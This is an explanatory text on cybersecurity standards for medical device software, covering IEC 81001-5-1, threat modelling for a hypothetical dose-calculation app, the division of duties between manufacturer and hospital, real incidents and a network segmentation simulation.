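The manufacturer must adopt secure coding rules and review whether the programmers followed them. Typical rules ban functions with known weaknesses and require the software to check all input that crosses a trust boundary. A 200-character limit on patient names could have stopped the attack on the message library, but only if the app applied the limit before passing the message to the library. The manufacturer must also protect its development computers. Otherwise an attacker could insert malicious code that hospitals would receive in an official release.

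### Three threats to the app

Part of the app's threat model could look like this:

| Threat | Requirement | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH-1: Someone on the wireless network imitates the record system and sends a false weight | SEC-11: The app accepts patient data only from the hospital's record system | Encrypted connection, with a check of the record system's digital certificate | Connect the app to a fake record system with a forged certificate, an expired one and none; the app must reject all three |
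| TH-2: A thief copies patient data from a stolen tablet | SEC-12: Nobody can read stored patient data without a valid login | Encryption, and deletion of stored data after 24 hours | Give a tester a locked tablet for 3 days; the tester must not recover any patient's name |
| TH-3: An attacker sends hospitals an altered dosing table | SEC-13: The app installs only dosing tables that the manufacturer has approved | Digital signature on every table | Change one dose in a signed table; the app must refuse to install it |

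The control for TH-1 does not stop an attacker who changes the record itself, because the genuine record system would then send the false weight. As a second layer, the app could warn the nurse when a weight differs by more than 20% from the previous one. This would catch a change from 20 kg to 40 kg, but an attacker who knew the limit could change 20 kg to 23 kg, and the app would show 345 mg instead of 300 mg without a warning. A lower limit would catch more attacks but produce more false alarms, because children gain weight as they grow.

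The same control creates a safety problem. If the hospital forgets to renew its certificate, every tablet will reject the genuine record system at the same moment. The manufacturer could warn the IT department 30 days earlier and let nurses enter weights by hand. It would then have to analyse typing errors, such as 200 kg entered for 20 kg.

The test for TH-3 is too weak because a signature proves that the manufacturer approved a table, but not that the table is current. An attacker could send hospitals table 13, which has a genuine signature but contains a dose the manufacturer has since corrected. The app should therefore also refuse older tables. But IEC 82304-1 requires the manufacturer to plan for customers who need to return to an earlier version, so the manufacturer might let only a hospital administrator approve an older table.

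### Four kinds of security test

The standard distinguishes four kinds of test. The first checks whether the software meets its security requirements, including when it receives invalid input. The second checks the responses to the threats in the threat model, as the tests in the table do. The third, vulnerability testing, looks for weaknesses, for example by scanning the message library for known faults. The fourth is penetration testing, where a tester might well have thought of sending the old dosing table even though nobody had listed it as a threat.

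King & Spalding's *New Standard Maps Medical Device Software Development Standard to Health Software* (2022), a client alert from an American law firm, predicts that these tests will be a significant change for companies that have not based their security planning on threat models.

The standard requires the manufacturer to manage conflicts of interest between testers and developers. Developers may find it hard to attack their own design, partly because they share its assumptions and partly because every finding means more work for them. The manufacturer can use a separate internal team or an outside company. PMDA's *医療機器のサイバーセキュリティ要件に対するJIS T 81001-5-1の適用について*, which explains how the regulator applies the Japanese version, confirms that a third party need not do the tests. King & Spalding expects small companies to have trouble proving independence. In a team of four, everyone may have written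 part of the software, so paying an outsider for a few days may be the simplest solution.

### Why the tasks do not depend on the safety class

PMDA points out that manufacturers select tasks by safety class under IEC 62304 but not under IEC 81001-5-1. Security under IEC 81001-5-1 covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, even where nobody could get hurt.

The class A reporting program with 200,000 patients' names and diagnoses therefore needs a threat model, just as the class C app does. The team would have to diagram the program's connection to the record system, which a team working to IEC 62304 alone might never do. They would then probably notice that an account used only for counting doses has permission to change weights.

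Connectivity matters more than the class. PMDA says a manufacturer need not apply the standard to a device with no external connection, but even a USB port that can carry data makes an analysis necessary. The manufacturer must document its reasons for leaving tasks out, and someone with security expertise must review those reasons.

The standard does have a classification of its own, which sorts components by who deals with their security risks after release:

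| Category | Possible example for the app | What the manufacturer does |
|---|---|---|
| Maintained software | Message library | Manages known risks before release, informs customers about updates and supplies them |
| Supported software | Tablet operating system | Manages known risks before release and informs customers about updates, but does not supply them |
| Required software | Old printing component whose supplier no longer fixes it | Manages known risks before release |

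The categories confused enough readers that the committee issued an official interpretation, IEC's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025). It explains why a manufacturer does not supply every update itself. If several products in a hospital share a database, an update that suits one may stop another from working, so the hospital has to decide when to install it.

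A manufacturer can also move a component to a lower category later. If the supplier abandons the message library, for example, the manufacturer may no longer be able to get updates and could reclassify the library as required software. It would then have to reassess its duties and make sure it transfers the risk to the hospital properly. IEC notes that the manufacturer can still protect the product by other means. Even so, a hospital that bought the app when the library was maintained would be worse off, so it would benefit from a contract that requires notice of such changes.

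### Release, updates and vulnerability reports

Before release, the manufacturer must deal with the security problems its tests found. It must give customers a way, such as a digital signature, to check that nobody has altered the files, and it must protect the private keys used for signing. Anyone who stole the app's signing key could sign a false dosing table, and the control for TH-3 would fail.

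The people who install and run the app also need guidance. PMDA lists secure operation, account management and remaining security risks among the topics. The manufacturer must explain how to remove sensitive data when a hospital stops using the product. For the app, the guidance would include the assumptions about personal accounts and the encrypted network. An annex adds instructions for turning off unneeded functions and a description of the protections expected from the environment. However, IEC excludes the detailed content of accompanying documents from the standard's scope and leaves the hospital's own security work to planned later parts of the series.

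The standard's requirements for the period after a product's release fill several of the gaps in the case of the vulnerable message library. The manufacturer must review information from public incident reports, so it could no longer wait for a hospital to complain. It must be able to receive reports from researchers, analyse each vulnerability, and decide whether and how to respond. It must have a procedure for telling users and regulators about vulnerabilities in good time. If the fault is in another company's source code, the manufacturer informs that company. It must also review unresolved problems regularly, which according to PMDA means at least with each product release.

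The manufacturer could leave the library as it is and change the specified environment instead, by stating that the tablets must run on a separate network. This may be the quickest protection, but it shifts the work and the cost to the hospital.

King & Spalding complain that the standard puts less emphasis on the SBOM, the list of a product's components, than American regulators do, and mentions it only in a note to an annex. PMDA says that clause 8 in effect requires manufacturers to manage their records so that they can produce one. The two views are compatible, because a manufacturer that can produce an SBOM doesn't necessarily give it to every hospital. A hospital without the SBOM has to ask whether a product contains version 4.3.0 of the message library instead of looking it up.

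The manufacturer must also set a time limit for checking and delivering security updates, and verify that each update removes the vulnerability. As under the two older standards, it chooses the limit itself.

### Can a manufacturer use the standard without IEC 62304?

IEC 81001-5-1 can in principle be used without IEC 62304. King & Spalding report that an annex expressly states this, and IEC lists no normative references, meaning other documents that a user must apply. The Johner Institute writes that IEC 81001-5-1 requires a development process according to IEC 62304. That is the usual practice, but the text does not require it.

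King & Spalding nevertheless expect difficulty, because the security tasks build on work that IEC 62304 organises. They name controls for SOUP, architectural design, safety risk management, problem resolution and documented reviews. Suppose a company that makes a sleep-tracking app has no written description of its architecture and no problem resolution process. It would need both before it could review the architecture for security and route vulnerabilities through that process, so it would have to do much of what IEC 62304 requires. A company that makes medical devices already does most of this, so IEC 81001-5-1 adds less work for it.

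Software released before the standard came out can take a shorter route under Annex F, which calls it transitional health software. The manufacturer does not have to repeat the development work. For the desktop dose calculator from 2003, it would:

1. apply the general requirements in clause 4;
2. document the program's security requirements and test the whole system against them;
3. assess and control the security risks, and write or update the guidelines for secure operation and user accounts;
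4. judge whether the remaining risk allows continued use, and record the reasons with the version number;
5. plan how to meet the clauses on maintenance, risk, configuration and problem resolution, and then carry out those activities.

The manufacturer can then claim conformity with Annex F, but not with the whole standard. This route is deliberately stricter than IEC 62304's route for legacy software. PMDA explains that the older route lets a manufacturer justify a program without changing it, which is inadequate when attacks change so fast. The 2003 program may have worked safely for two decades with one password for the whole ward, but only because nobody tried to misuse it. The manufacturer could rewrite the login or require hospitals to keep the program on a computer without a network connection.

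### The match with European guidance

In *On Medical Device Cybersecurity Compliance in EU*, Granlund, Vedenpää and colleagues (2021) compared a draft of the standard with MDCG 2019-16, the cybersecurity guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group. They listed the parts of the draft that covered each of the guidance's eight practices. "Secure implementation", for example, corresponded to the draft's provisions on planning, coding, file integrity and private keys. They found the two documents well aligned, considered the draft more practical, and urged regulators and manufacturers to adopt it without delay.

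The match between the draft and the European guidance is expected because they share a source, IEC 62443-4-1. The draft takes its tasks from that standard, and the guidance's eight practices have the same names as the standard's eight. Granlund and colleagues compared the texts at the level of headings and did not test any product or company, so the match doesn't show that following either document makes products more secure.

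Their table is also based on a committee draft from September 2019, which still had the number IEC 80001-5-1 and a clause 10. The requirements in the published standard end at clause 9. The broad comparison still holds, but a manufacturer should not copy the table's clause numbers into its documents.

### One risk process or two

The American association AAMI has published two documents on security risk management. TIR57 (2016) is a technical report on its principles, and ANSI/AAMI SW96 (2023) is a standard for device manufacturers. Under TIR57, a manufacturer runs security and safety risk management as parallel processes. It feeds any security risk that could affect safety into the safety process, and checks whether the controls for either one weaken the other.

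The expired certificate shows how security and safety measures can affect each other. The security team wants the app to reject it, while the safety team asks what a nurse will do at 3 a.m. without weights. Accepting expired certificates at night would be a convenient safety measure, but it would expose the app to TH-1.

PMDA notes an earlier view that ISO 14971 could not fully cope with security risks. The 2019 edition explicitly covers the security of data and systems, and IEC 81001-5-1 lets manufacturers handle security within the same process if they translate the terms properly and add the security tasks. Granlund and colleagues prefer separate processes because security involves a broader idea of risk. A small company may do better with one process, since the same few people would run both. It would then have to make sure it still addresses security risks that don't threaten patients'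 safety, such as a leak of their names.

Security risk files can become long and repetitive, and companies often keep them as ordinary text that a computer cannot check. *Supporting Cybersecurity Risk Management for Medical Devices via the SECUMAN Ontology* (Diller, Esslinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal vocabulary for these files, with rules that a program can check. SECUMAN draws on IEC 81001-5-1, TIR57 and SW96. Each analysed risk must have exactly one threat with its context, exactly one component through which the attack enters and exactly one initial risk level, plus at least one affected asset and at least one impact. Once the manufacturer has chosen its controls, the file must also contain the remaining risk level and an argument that the controls are adequate, with a test report.

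If the app's manufacturer forgot to attach the report on the fake record system, the program would flag the omission. It would not detect that the test for TH-3 omits old dosing tables, because it checks the file's structure and not whether a control is good enough. Manufacturers can add their own scales and have the program reject high remaining risks. In one example from Diller and colleagues, a risk counts as critical only if the attacker's profile, the exposure and the impact are all above set levels. Recording the exposure one level too low could therefore keep a critical risk from being classed as critical.

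Diller and colleagues studied real risk files while designing the vocabulary, and checked it with software tools for logical inconsistencies and common modelling mistakes. They illustrate the format with one example risk. They report no trial with manufacturers or auditors, so it is unknown how many omissions SECUMAN would find in practice or how much time it would save. The most useful result so far is probably the list of what every risk entry should contain, which a manufacturer could apply without the program.

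### Process standards and product standards

IEC 81001-5-1 is a process standard, like IEC 62304. It requires the manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable security risk, but doesn't specify the criteria. Suppose one company gives its tester a locked tablet for three days and another allows three hours. Both have carried out a penetration test and both may pass, even though a thief would have no time limit. The Johner Institute likewise finds the standard too abstract in places. For example, the standard requires only that the manufacturer document the security context, whereas the institute would prefer a list of every neighbouring system and every role that can interact with the product.

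A product standard describes what the finished product must do. For security functions, PMDA refers manufacturers to documents such as the technical report IEC TR 60601-4-5 (IEC, 2021). The report assigns security requirements to capability levels, which describe how much protection a product can provide. It also gives example criteria for choosing a target level for typical environments. The idea of levels comes from the industrial IEC 62443 series, in which level 1 protects against casual misuse and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

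Suppose the manufacturer chooses target level 2 for an ordinary ward, but the app's login reaches only level 1. Comparing the two levels reveals the shortfall, so the manufacturer can improve the login or tell the hospital what extra protection to add. Under the process standard alone, the same login could pass every test if the manufacturer had set a weak requirement for it.

IEC 81001-5-1 does not make the report's levels mandatory. Choosing a target level also requires knowing the environment, and a manufacturer that sells the app to 300 hospitals cannot inspect each one. It has to choose a level for a typical ward, but a hospital that lets visitors use the same wireless network as its tablets may need a higher one.

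## Do the standards neglect security where the software is deployed?

Critics say that IEC 62304 and IEC 82304-1 do too little to address security where software is deployed. A hospital can, for example, run well-built software on badly maintained tablets. Newaz, Sikder and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues in Modern Healthcare Systems*, write that the international standards for healthcare devices cover development and design risk assessment but are "not focused on the specific security requirements within the sophisticated deployment setting". The deployment setting is the network, devices, accounts, people and procedures around the installed software. For the dose-calculation app, it includes the tablets, the wireless network, the record system and the nurses who log in.

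### Where the criticism comes from

The criticism takes up about a page of a 40-page survey by Newaz and colleagues, most of which classifies attacks on health devices and possible defences. They put it under the heading "Lack of standard communication protocols", although neither standard is a communication protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages between devices). IEC 82304-1 also excludes software built into health hardware, but they write that it applies when health software is part of a physical device.

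The source they cite for this description is Williams and Woodward's *Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in medical devices* (2015), which appeared more than a year before IEC published IEC 82304-1, so it could describe only a draft. Williams and Woodward do support the general concern about deployment, arguing that preventing incidents requires understanding the operational environment as well as listing technical vulnerabilities. But they count standards among the remedies, along with governance, resilience measures, better reporting and regulation.

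Bracciale, Loreti and Bianchi (2023) repeat the criticism in a milder form in *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services*. Citing two earlier works, they say that many standards do not deal directly with cybersecurity but may cover related aspects of design, since many vulnerabilities come from poor software design. Neither they nor Newaz and colleagues examine the standards' clauses, so the repetition adds little support for the criticism.

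Bracciale and colleagues searched 92 million public purchase records from 36 countries for medical devices with known vulnerabilities. They found 14,478 such purchases by 1,241 health facilities. On average, the vulnerability was published 3.2 years after the purchase, so even a hospital that installed every patch the day it was released would have used a vulnerable device for years. About 20% of the vulnerabilities were critical, compared with 9.8% for software in general.

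The study gives good reason to worry about medical devices, but it is weak evidence that the standards neglect security in deployment, because its figures describe what hospitals bought, not how they set it up. The most common weakness, in 9% of cases, was a password or key written permanently into the program, which is a design fault. The data are also rough. The abstract gives 661 distinct vulnerabilities but the results section gives 150, some of the purchases were of consumables such as defibrillator pads, and the records do not show which devices have since been patched.

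### The argument step by step

The criticism can be set out as four claims:

1. The security of medical software depends partly on the setting in which it runs.
2. The standards cover only development and design risk assessment.
3. They therefore contain no specific security requirements for the setting.
4. Health devices lack basic protection as a result, and researchers should work towards a common communication standard.

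Security depends on the setting. In *Cybersecurity in Hospitals*, a 2018 interview study, one participant reported having to deal with 8,000 iPhones, 2,000 Android phones and 2,000 iPads. Another counted about 800 families of medical devices and said most organisations have only two or three dozen comparable control systems. Some manufacturers also hand out free samples, which can reach the network without any risk assessment.

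Bracciale and colleagues discuss an infusion pump whose designers had guarded against memory faults but trusted everything that arrived over the network. Some of its network commands needed no authentication. That is dangerous in a hospital with 12,000 phones and tablets, though it would do little harm on a network with only trustworthy devices.

IEC 62304 and IEC 82304-1 both cover maintenance as well as development, and IEC 82304-1 continues to the product's disposal, so the claim that the standards cover only development is too narrow. The claim is false for the survey's list of standards as a whole, because the list also includes the IEC 80001 series, which concerns deployment. Newaz and colleagues misnumber this series as "8001" and describe it as defining roles and responsibilities for IT networks with medical devices.

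Critics are mostly right that the standards lack specific security requirements for the setting where the software runs. Neither standard requires an app to withstand an attacker on the same wireless network, or sets any other level of protection for that setting. A 2019 draft of a new edition of IEC 62304 explicitly excluded the steps after release from its scope, except for software maintenance. The excluded steps included configuration, integration with other systems, go-live, clinical use and operations.

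The draft never came into force, and the current text excludes validation and final release but omits the draft's longer list of exclusions. Still, the draft is good evidence of what the drafters thought the standard was for. Its list covers almost everything the hospital's IT department does with the app, such as connecting it to the record system (integration) and choosing when the screen locks (configuration).

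The strength of this criticism depends on whom the missing requirements would apply to, which Newaz and colleagues do not specify. Rules for hospitals, such as keeping tablets off the guest network, would not belong in a standard for manufacturers. The criticism is much stronger if they mean that manufacturers should have to design and test for a realistic hospital network, because IEC 62304 could require that and does not.

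A common communication standard would help only a little. Even if every device encrypted its messages in the same way, ten nurses could still share one password and the tablets could still miss their updates. A universal solution also fits poorly with the survey's own discussion of logins, where Newaz and colleagues point out that proximity cards may suit routine contact with patients but not an operating room, and that a single password may be enough for temperature readings but not for data on a hospital server.

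### What can a manufacturer do about a network it does not control?

Defenders of the standards can reply that the app's manufacturer does not run the hospital's network. The manufacturer cannot stop an electrician from plugging a tablet charger into the wrong socket, or a ward manager from giving visitors the staff wireless password. Making it responsible for these things would probably lead to longer disclaimers without making wards safer.

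But a manufacturer can turn some of its assumptions into features of the product. It can make the app reject shared accounts instead of asking for personal accounts in the manual, and have the app check the operating system version when it starts instead of recommending a supported one.

The second feature could disable 400 tablets on the same morning if support for the operating system ended on 30 June and the app refused to start on 1 July. It would be better to warn the IT department from April and let the hospital postpone the block for a limited time. Some tablets would stay vulnerable for longer, but losing all dose calculations at once would also be unsafe.

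IEC 82304-1 also requires security and network information in the technical description, which helps more when the manufacturer is specific. "Use the app only on a secure network" is nearly useless, whereas "The app needs an encrypted connection to the record system and no other connection" lets a network engineer block everything else. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Medical Technology and Health IT Joint Security Plan v2* (2024), a voluntary American plan, has an appendix with example security documentation for customers, which manufacturers can use as a model.

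Hospitals and patients may be unable to follow even good security instructions. According to Bracciale and colleagues, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends restricting access in almost all of its advisories on medical devices, for example by separating networks. But the Medfusion 4000 syringe pump uses the internet to update its drug library, so a hospital that disconnects it loses a useful function. Patients use the MiniMed 508 insulin pump at home and in the street, where no hospital network protects it. Manufacturers have to build protection into such products.

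### IEC 80001-1, IEC TS 81001-2-2 and the MDS2 form

Another reply is that other documents cover deployment. The main one for hospitals is IEC 80001-1, *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2021). It sets general requirements for preserving safety, effectiveness and security before, during and after an organisation connects a health IT system to its infrastructure. It is meant for the organisations that plan, implement and maintain such systems, and covers leadership, responsibilities, resources and the involvement of other parties.

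The hospital follows much the same steps as a device manufacturer under ISO 14971. Before connecting the app, for example, it would ask what happens if the record system is down for a day, or if another program on the tablets slows the app. It would ask these questions again before moving the tablets to a new wireless network.

IEC 80001-1 covers the deployment setting, so the claim that nobody has written a standard for it is wrong. The standard is a weaker reply to the complaint about specific requirements. The first edition expressly did not specify acceptable risk levels (IEC, 2010), and the second edition also consists of general requirements for risk management. A hospital could analyse the risk of putting its tablets on the guest network, accept it and still have complete records. IEC 80001-1 is also voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. IEC and ISO have listed the 2021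 edition for revision since February 2026.

The 2025 specification IEC TS 81001-2-2 is more concrete. It describes 17 security capabilities, including security updates, backup and disaster recovery, and the authentication of other devices on the network. For each, it gives a goal and explains what users need. An annex links the capabilities to detailed controls in other security standards.

One goal of the entry on updates is a clear agreement on who is technically responsible for each part of patch management, for both the software and its environment. The two older standards hardly address this. IEC also says that customers need to know the expected patch schedule, and that hospital IT staff need timely information about patches the manufacturer has assessed.

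However, IEC describes the catalogue as informative and says that the document "does not contain sufficient detail for exact specification of requirements". A few sentences are binding, including one that requires clear communication of any security capability that customers can configure. But the scope excludes the hospital's and the manufacturer's security policies and their decisions about how much risk to tolerate.

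These exclusions matter a great deal for the app. Under the entry on automatic logoff, a hospital should be able to set the time limit, and even turn the function off, to suit its own policy. The manufacturer can provide good automatic logoff and the hospital can disable it without either departing from the catalogue. There may be a sound reason to disable it in an emergency room, but probably not on an ordinary ward. The specification leaves that decision to the hospital's policy, which it does not cover.

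The third document is the *Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security* (2019), a form known as MDS2 and published by the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA) in the United States. The manufacturer fills in the form, and the hospital uses it to assess the product. According to TechNation, a magazine for medical equipment technicians, the form has 240 questions on 23 security capabilities. Two of the questions cover whether the device installs software updates automatically and whether the manufacturer tells customers when it has approved an update.

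Bracciale and colleagues note that one of the form's questions would have exposed the missing authentication in the infusion pump. But they also point out that, because the answers are only true or false, a manufacturer can truthfully report that its product encrypts stored data even if it uses the encryption badly. Similarly, the app's manufacturer could answer "yes" when asked whether the app authenticates the record system, even if the app accepts a certificate that expired last year.

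Someone also has to read the answers, and a hospital with 800 device families would have 192,000 of them (800 × 240). A security specialist might look first for products that are connected to the network, hold patient data and no longer receive updates. A purchasing department that only counted the "yes" answers would be using the form badly, and NEMA warns that the information may be inappropriate for purposes other than security risk assessment. The trade magazine Today's Medical Developments reports that the form is voluntary, so a hospital may have to insist on it before buying.

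Together, these documents show that standardization also covers software after it leaves the manufacturer, contrary to what the critics suggest. They still leave a gap, because a manufacturer can comply with IEC 62304 and IEC 82304-1 while its customer has never heard of IEC 80001-1, and nothing in the manufacturer's two standards would reveal this.

### Who looks after the app in the hospital?

Neither of the manufacturer's standards prescribes a division of labour with the hospital. The following one would be reasonable:

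| Task | Manufacturer | Hospital | How the task can fall between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet updates | Tests the app with new versions of the operating system and announces the results | Installs the updates | The hospital waits for approval while the manufacturer waits for its next planned test |
| Accounts | Builds the login and the user roles | Creates accounts and closes them when staff leave | The hospital closes a nurse's main account, but the app keeps its own list of users |
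| Network separation | Lists the connections that the app needs | Blocks all others | A new version needs one more connection, so the hospital gives the tablets access to the whole internet |
| Backups | Provides a way to export settings and the log of doses | Makes copies and practises restoring them | The hospital backs up the record system, but the log is on the tablets |
| Emergency access | Builds an emergency login that records each use | Decides who may use it and reviews the records | Staff tape the emergency code to the wall and nobody reviews the records |

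Tablets can go without a security update for months even if everyone follows the rules. Suppose the operating system's supplier releases an urgent security update on 3 April. The hospital's policy is to install such updates within 14 days, but the app's documents say that customers should wait for the manufacturer's approval. The manufacturer tests new versions at the end of each quarter and approves this one on 30 June. The hospital installs it on 14 July, so the tablets remain vulnerable for 102 days after the update's release.

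An auditor would find nothing wrong at either organisation. The manufacturer and the hospital could prevent the delay by agreeing in the purchase contract, for example, that the manufacturer will test urgent updates within five working days and that the hospital may decide for itself if the manufacturer misses the deadline. IEC TS 81001-2-2 calls for such an agreement but leaves the parties to choose the deadline.

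The problem with accounts is harder to notice because the app still works normally. Suppose a nurse leaves in May and the hospital closes the nurse's account for computers and email. The manufacturer assumed that the IT department would also delete the nurse from the app's own list of users, while the IT department assumed that the app used the hospital's central list. In August, the nurse's old login to the app still works on any tablet. The manufacturer could avoid this by connecting the app to the central list, but then nobody could log in if that list were unavailable, which is one reason to have an emergency login.

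An emergency login is also a target. Newaz and colleagues warn that an attacker may obtain a key that doctors and emergency staff share, and then interfere with treatment. The manufacturer could have the app message the ward manager whenever someone uses the emergency login. The manager will probably ask why if this happens once a month, but will soon stop reading the messages if staff use it 30 times a night because ordinary logins are too slow. In that case, the hospital needs a faster ordinary login more than a stricter rule.

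Backing up the app is not enough either, because the app cannot calculate a dose without the patient's data. Newaz and colleagues describe a 2016 ransomware attack that shut down the Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center's network in Los Angeles for ten days. Staff could not read medical records or use medical equipment until the hospital paid a $17,000 ransom. Across the incidents in their survey, they report an average of 12 days to restore limited access and six weeks to restore full access. During such an attack, a current dosing table on paper might be more useful to the nurses than a backup of the app.

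### Devices that outlive their support

The division of labour fails when the manufacturer stops supporting a product that the hospital still uses. Scanners and similar equipment often last much longer than ordinary software. According to the 2022 review *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps*, only the manufacturer can patch many devices or monitor them for vulnerabilities, so hospitals cannot apply their own measures. IEC also advises that, in general, nobody should patch or modify a medical device without explicit written instructions from the manufacturer.

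This advice is reasonable because an operating system patch could change how a scanner calculates a radiation dose, and the hospital can rarely test for that. But the advice assumes that a manufacturer is still there to give instructions.

Suppose the hospital still uses the manufacturer's desktop dose calculator from 2003, and it runs only on Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014. The hospital can:

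- disconnect the computer, but then it can no longer print labels on the network printer;
- allow a connection to the printer and nothing else;
- replace the program and train the staff again;
- keep everything as it is and accept the risk.

The second option may well be best for a year or two. But someone has to know that the computer exists, and large organisations lose track of equipment. Bracciale and colleagues mention a recall of mechanical ventilators in which 8,957 devices were still unaccounted for after two years. The recall was for a health hazard, not an attack, but a security notice has to reach the same wards.

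Support does not guarantee quick patches either. Bracciale and colleagues describe what happens after a software supplier releases one. The device manufacturer studies its effects, then verifies and certifies the change. The hospital tests it in its own setting, considering patient safety and the work schedule, before somebody installs it on every device. An attacker who reads about the vulnerability on the first day can exploit it until the patch is installed.

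### Product flaws, deployment failures and supplier outages

In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware directly affected around 50 hospitals in the United Kingdom, and many others shut down their computers as a precaution, according to Newaz and colleagues. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. This was a deployment failure for computers that the hospitals could have patched themselves, but hospitals and manufacturers shared responsibility for medical equipment that needed the manufacturer's approval before it could be patched.

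In a similar, older case, the malicious program Conficker infected 104 devices at a veterans' hospital in Tampa, Florida, including X-ray machines and a gamma camera. The infection came from a USB stick, and the devices lacked a Windows patch from 2008. A procedure for approving and installing Windows patches would have helped much more than better code in the X-ray software, but both the manufacturer and the hospital have to take part in such a procedure.

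Recent cases at GE HealthCare were product flaws. Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions*, summarise three recalls that the US Food and Drug Administration listed between March and August 2026:

- A flaw in Portrait Core could give an attacker privileged access and disrupt patient monitoring or alarms.
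- A flaw in the image viewer Centricity Universal Viewer could expose login details and allow someone to manipulate data.
- A flaw in the AW Server affected certain configurations of Revolution CT scanners.

These recalls concern vulnerabilities, and the summary does not mention any attack that used them. Secure design and testing by the manufacturer should reduce such problems. A hospital can limit who reaches the monitoring system over the network, but it cannot correct the code. In the scanner case, only some configurations had the problem, so the manufacturer's role and the hospital's are hard to separate completely.

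Two other incidents fit neither category. In 2021 an attack on the cloud service of Elekta, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, disrupted an information system for cancer treatment. Several healthcare organisations had to interrupt radiation treatment, although nobody had compromised the machines that deliver it. In August 2026 Boston Scientific reported a cyber incident that, according to Patel and colleagues, disrupted new activations of remote monitoring for certain heart devices.

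In these cases the weak point was the supplier's own operation. A hospital would have lost the service even if its tablets and network had been flawless. With a cloud service, the manufacturer runs part of the product as well as building it, although the debate about deployment usually assumes that the hospital runs it. If the app's manufacturer moved the dose calculation to its own server, hospitals would need fewer updates, but one attack on that server could stop calculations in all 300 hospitals at once.

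AI now also helps to find flaws in the systems around medical software. Patel and colleagues cite an October 2026 report by the news site Quartz that Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, had used AI to find security flaws that could expose patient records. The flaws involved possible unauthorised access and gaps in audit trails, the logs of who viewed or changed what, and raised concerns that someone could alter records.

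A flaw of this kind in the record system could matter as much for the app as a flaw in the app's own code. If an attacker used the flaw to change a child's weight and the audit trail were incomplete, investigators might never find out who did it. The app's manufacturer cannot patch the record system, but it can log the weights the app receives so that someone can compare them with the record later.

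AI can help suppliers find such flaws before attackers do, but it can also help attackers find them, which makes long delays between a patch's release and its installation more dangerous. A hospital that takes 102 days to update its tablets gives an attacker plenty of time to use AI to work out what the patch corrected.

### A simulation of segmented and connected networks

WannaCry spread from computer to computer, so one obvious defence is segmentation, which means dividing a network into parts with few connections between them. In October 2026, Patel and colleagues tested segmentation in a simulation of an invented hospital with 100 devices and services in five groups. Each has made-up scores for properties such as vulnerability, privileges and importance to patients.

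The computer first draws random pathways along which an attack could spread. Within a group, the probability of a pathway from one device to another is 6%. Between groups, it is 0.6% in the segmented network and 2.5% in the connected one. The attack then starts on some devices and spreads for three rounds. Patel and colleagues ran each scenario 100 times and calculated the average "cyber exposure", a count of compromised devices that gives more weight to important and privileged ones.

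| Experiment | Scenario | Cyber exposure | Compromised devices out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network structure | Segmented | 14.5 | 35.5 |
| Network structure | Connected | 22.6 | 55.6 |
| Security controls | None | 32.3 | 79.7 |
| Security controls | Prevention only | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Security controls | Containment only | 24.2 | 59.9 |
| Security controls | Both | 12.9 | 32.0 |

Exposure was 56.3% higher in the connected network than in the segmented one. Combining prevention, which makes the initial attack less likely to succeed, with containment, which slows its spread, reduced exposure by 60.1%. Across 20 randomly generated networks, exposure averaged 21.4 in the connected version and 14.7 in the segmented one, or about 46% higher when connected. The direction of the result is therefore stable within the model, but its size depends on which random network is generated.

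The direction of the result is also hardly surprising. If the five groups are the same size, the chosen probabilities produce about 160 pathways in the segmented network and about 310 in the connected one, so an attack will spread further in the connected network. The simulation does not address the interesting question of how many pathways a real hospital has.

The starting conditions are assumptions too. A device with middling scores for vulnerability and accessibility (0.5 each) has a 23% chance of being compromised at the start, before any adjustment for the attacker's use of AI or the hospital's prevention. That rate would be unusually high for most hospitals. Raising the setting for AI-assisted attackers from minimum to maximum increased exposure from 12.9 to 29.3, but the setting does not represent any particular AI system.

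Patel and colleagues also calculated an index of clinical impact. When they raised the score for how much treatment depended on the affected technology from 0.2 to 1.0, the index rose from 1.0 to 7.6 while cyber exposure stayed the same. Most of this rise comes from the formula, which multiplies the impact by the dependency score, so a fivefold increase in the score alone makes the index five times as high. Accounting for dependency is still sensible, because an attack on the app's tablets can change a child's dose and one on a computer that orders stationery cannot, even though the two may look identical to a network engineer.

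Adding 35 one-way pathways to a segmented network raised exposure by only about 4%. A version with two-way connections raised it by 50%, although it also had almost twice as many pathways. This supports giving the app read-only access to the record system. Read-only access does not protect the app itself, because a malicious message can still arrive with the weights.

The timing of the response also mattered. In one test, the hospital could isolate ten compromised devices, starting with those most important to patients. Exposure was 19.7 if it acted immediately and 24.9 if it waited two rounds. But the model includes only the benefit of disconnecting a device, not the harm to a patient who loses monitoring or treatment. It also leaves out staff, spare equipment, paper procedures and recovery.

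Patel and colleagues say that they did not calibrate the parameters with real data and that the results are not estimates of actual risk or patient harm. A hospital could use such a model to compare two plans for its network if it replaced the invented pathways with its real connections. To decide whether separating the tablets is worth the money, it would also need to know how often attacks succeed in similar hospitals and how long its wards can manage without the app.

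## What would the second edition of IEC 62304 change?

The planned second edition of IEC 62304 would cover all health software and replace the three safety classes with two levels of "process rigour". It would probably leave most security work to other standards. These changes come from drafts and are not requirements, so manufacturers can claim conformity only with the published edition.

### Drafts since 2014

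National committees comment on one or more committee drafts of an IEC standard, then vote on a "committee draft for vote" and later on a final draft. The second edition has never reached the final draft stage.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | A joint IEC and ISO team restarts work on a second edition |
| February 2018 | The first draft for vote fails |
| October 2019 | The second draft for vote goes out; it passes in IEC but fails in ISO and in CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical technology |
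| January 2021 | IEC circulates a third draft for vote |
| Around the start of 2022 | The project's status changes to "withdrawn" |
| Early 2025 | A new project circulates its first committee draft, which attracts almost 1,500 comments |
| Mid-2026 | The team plans a second committee draft |

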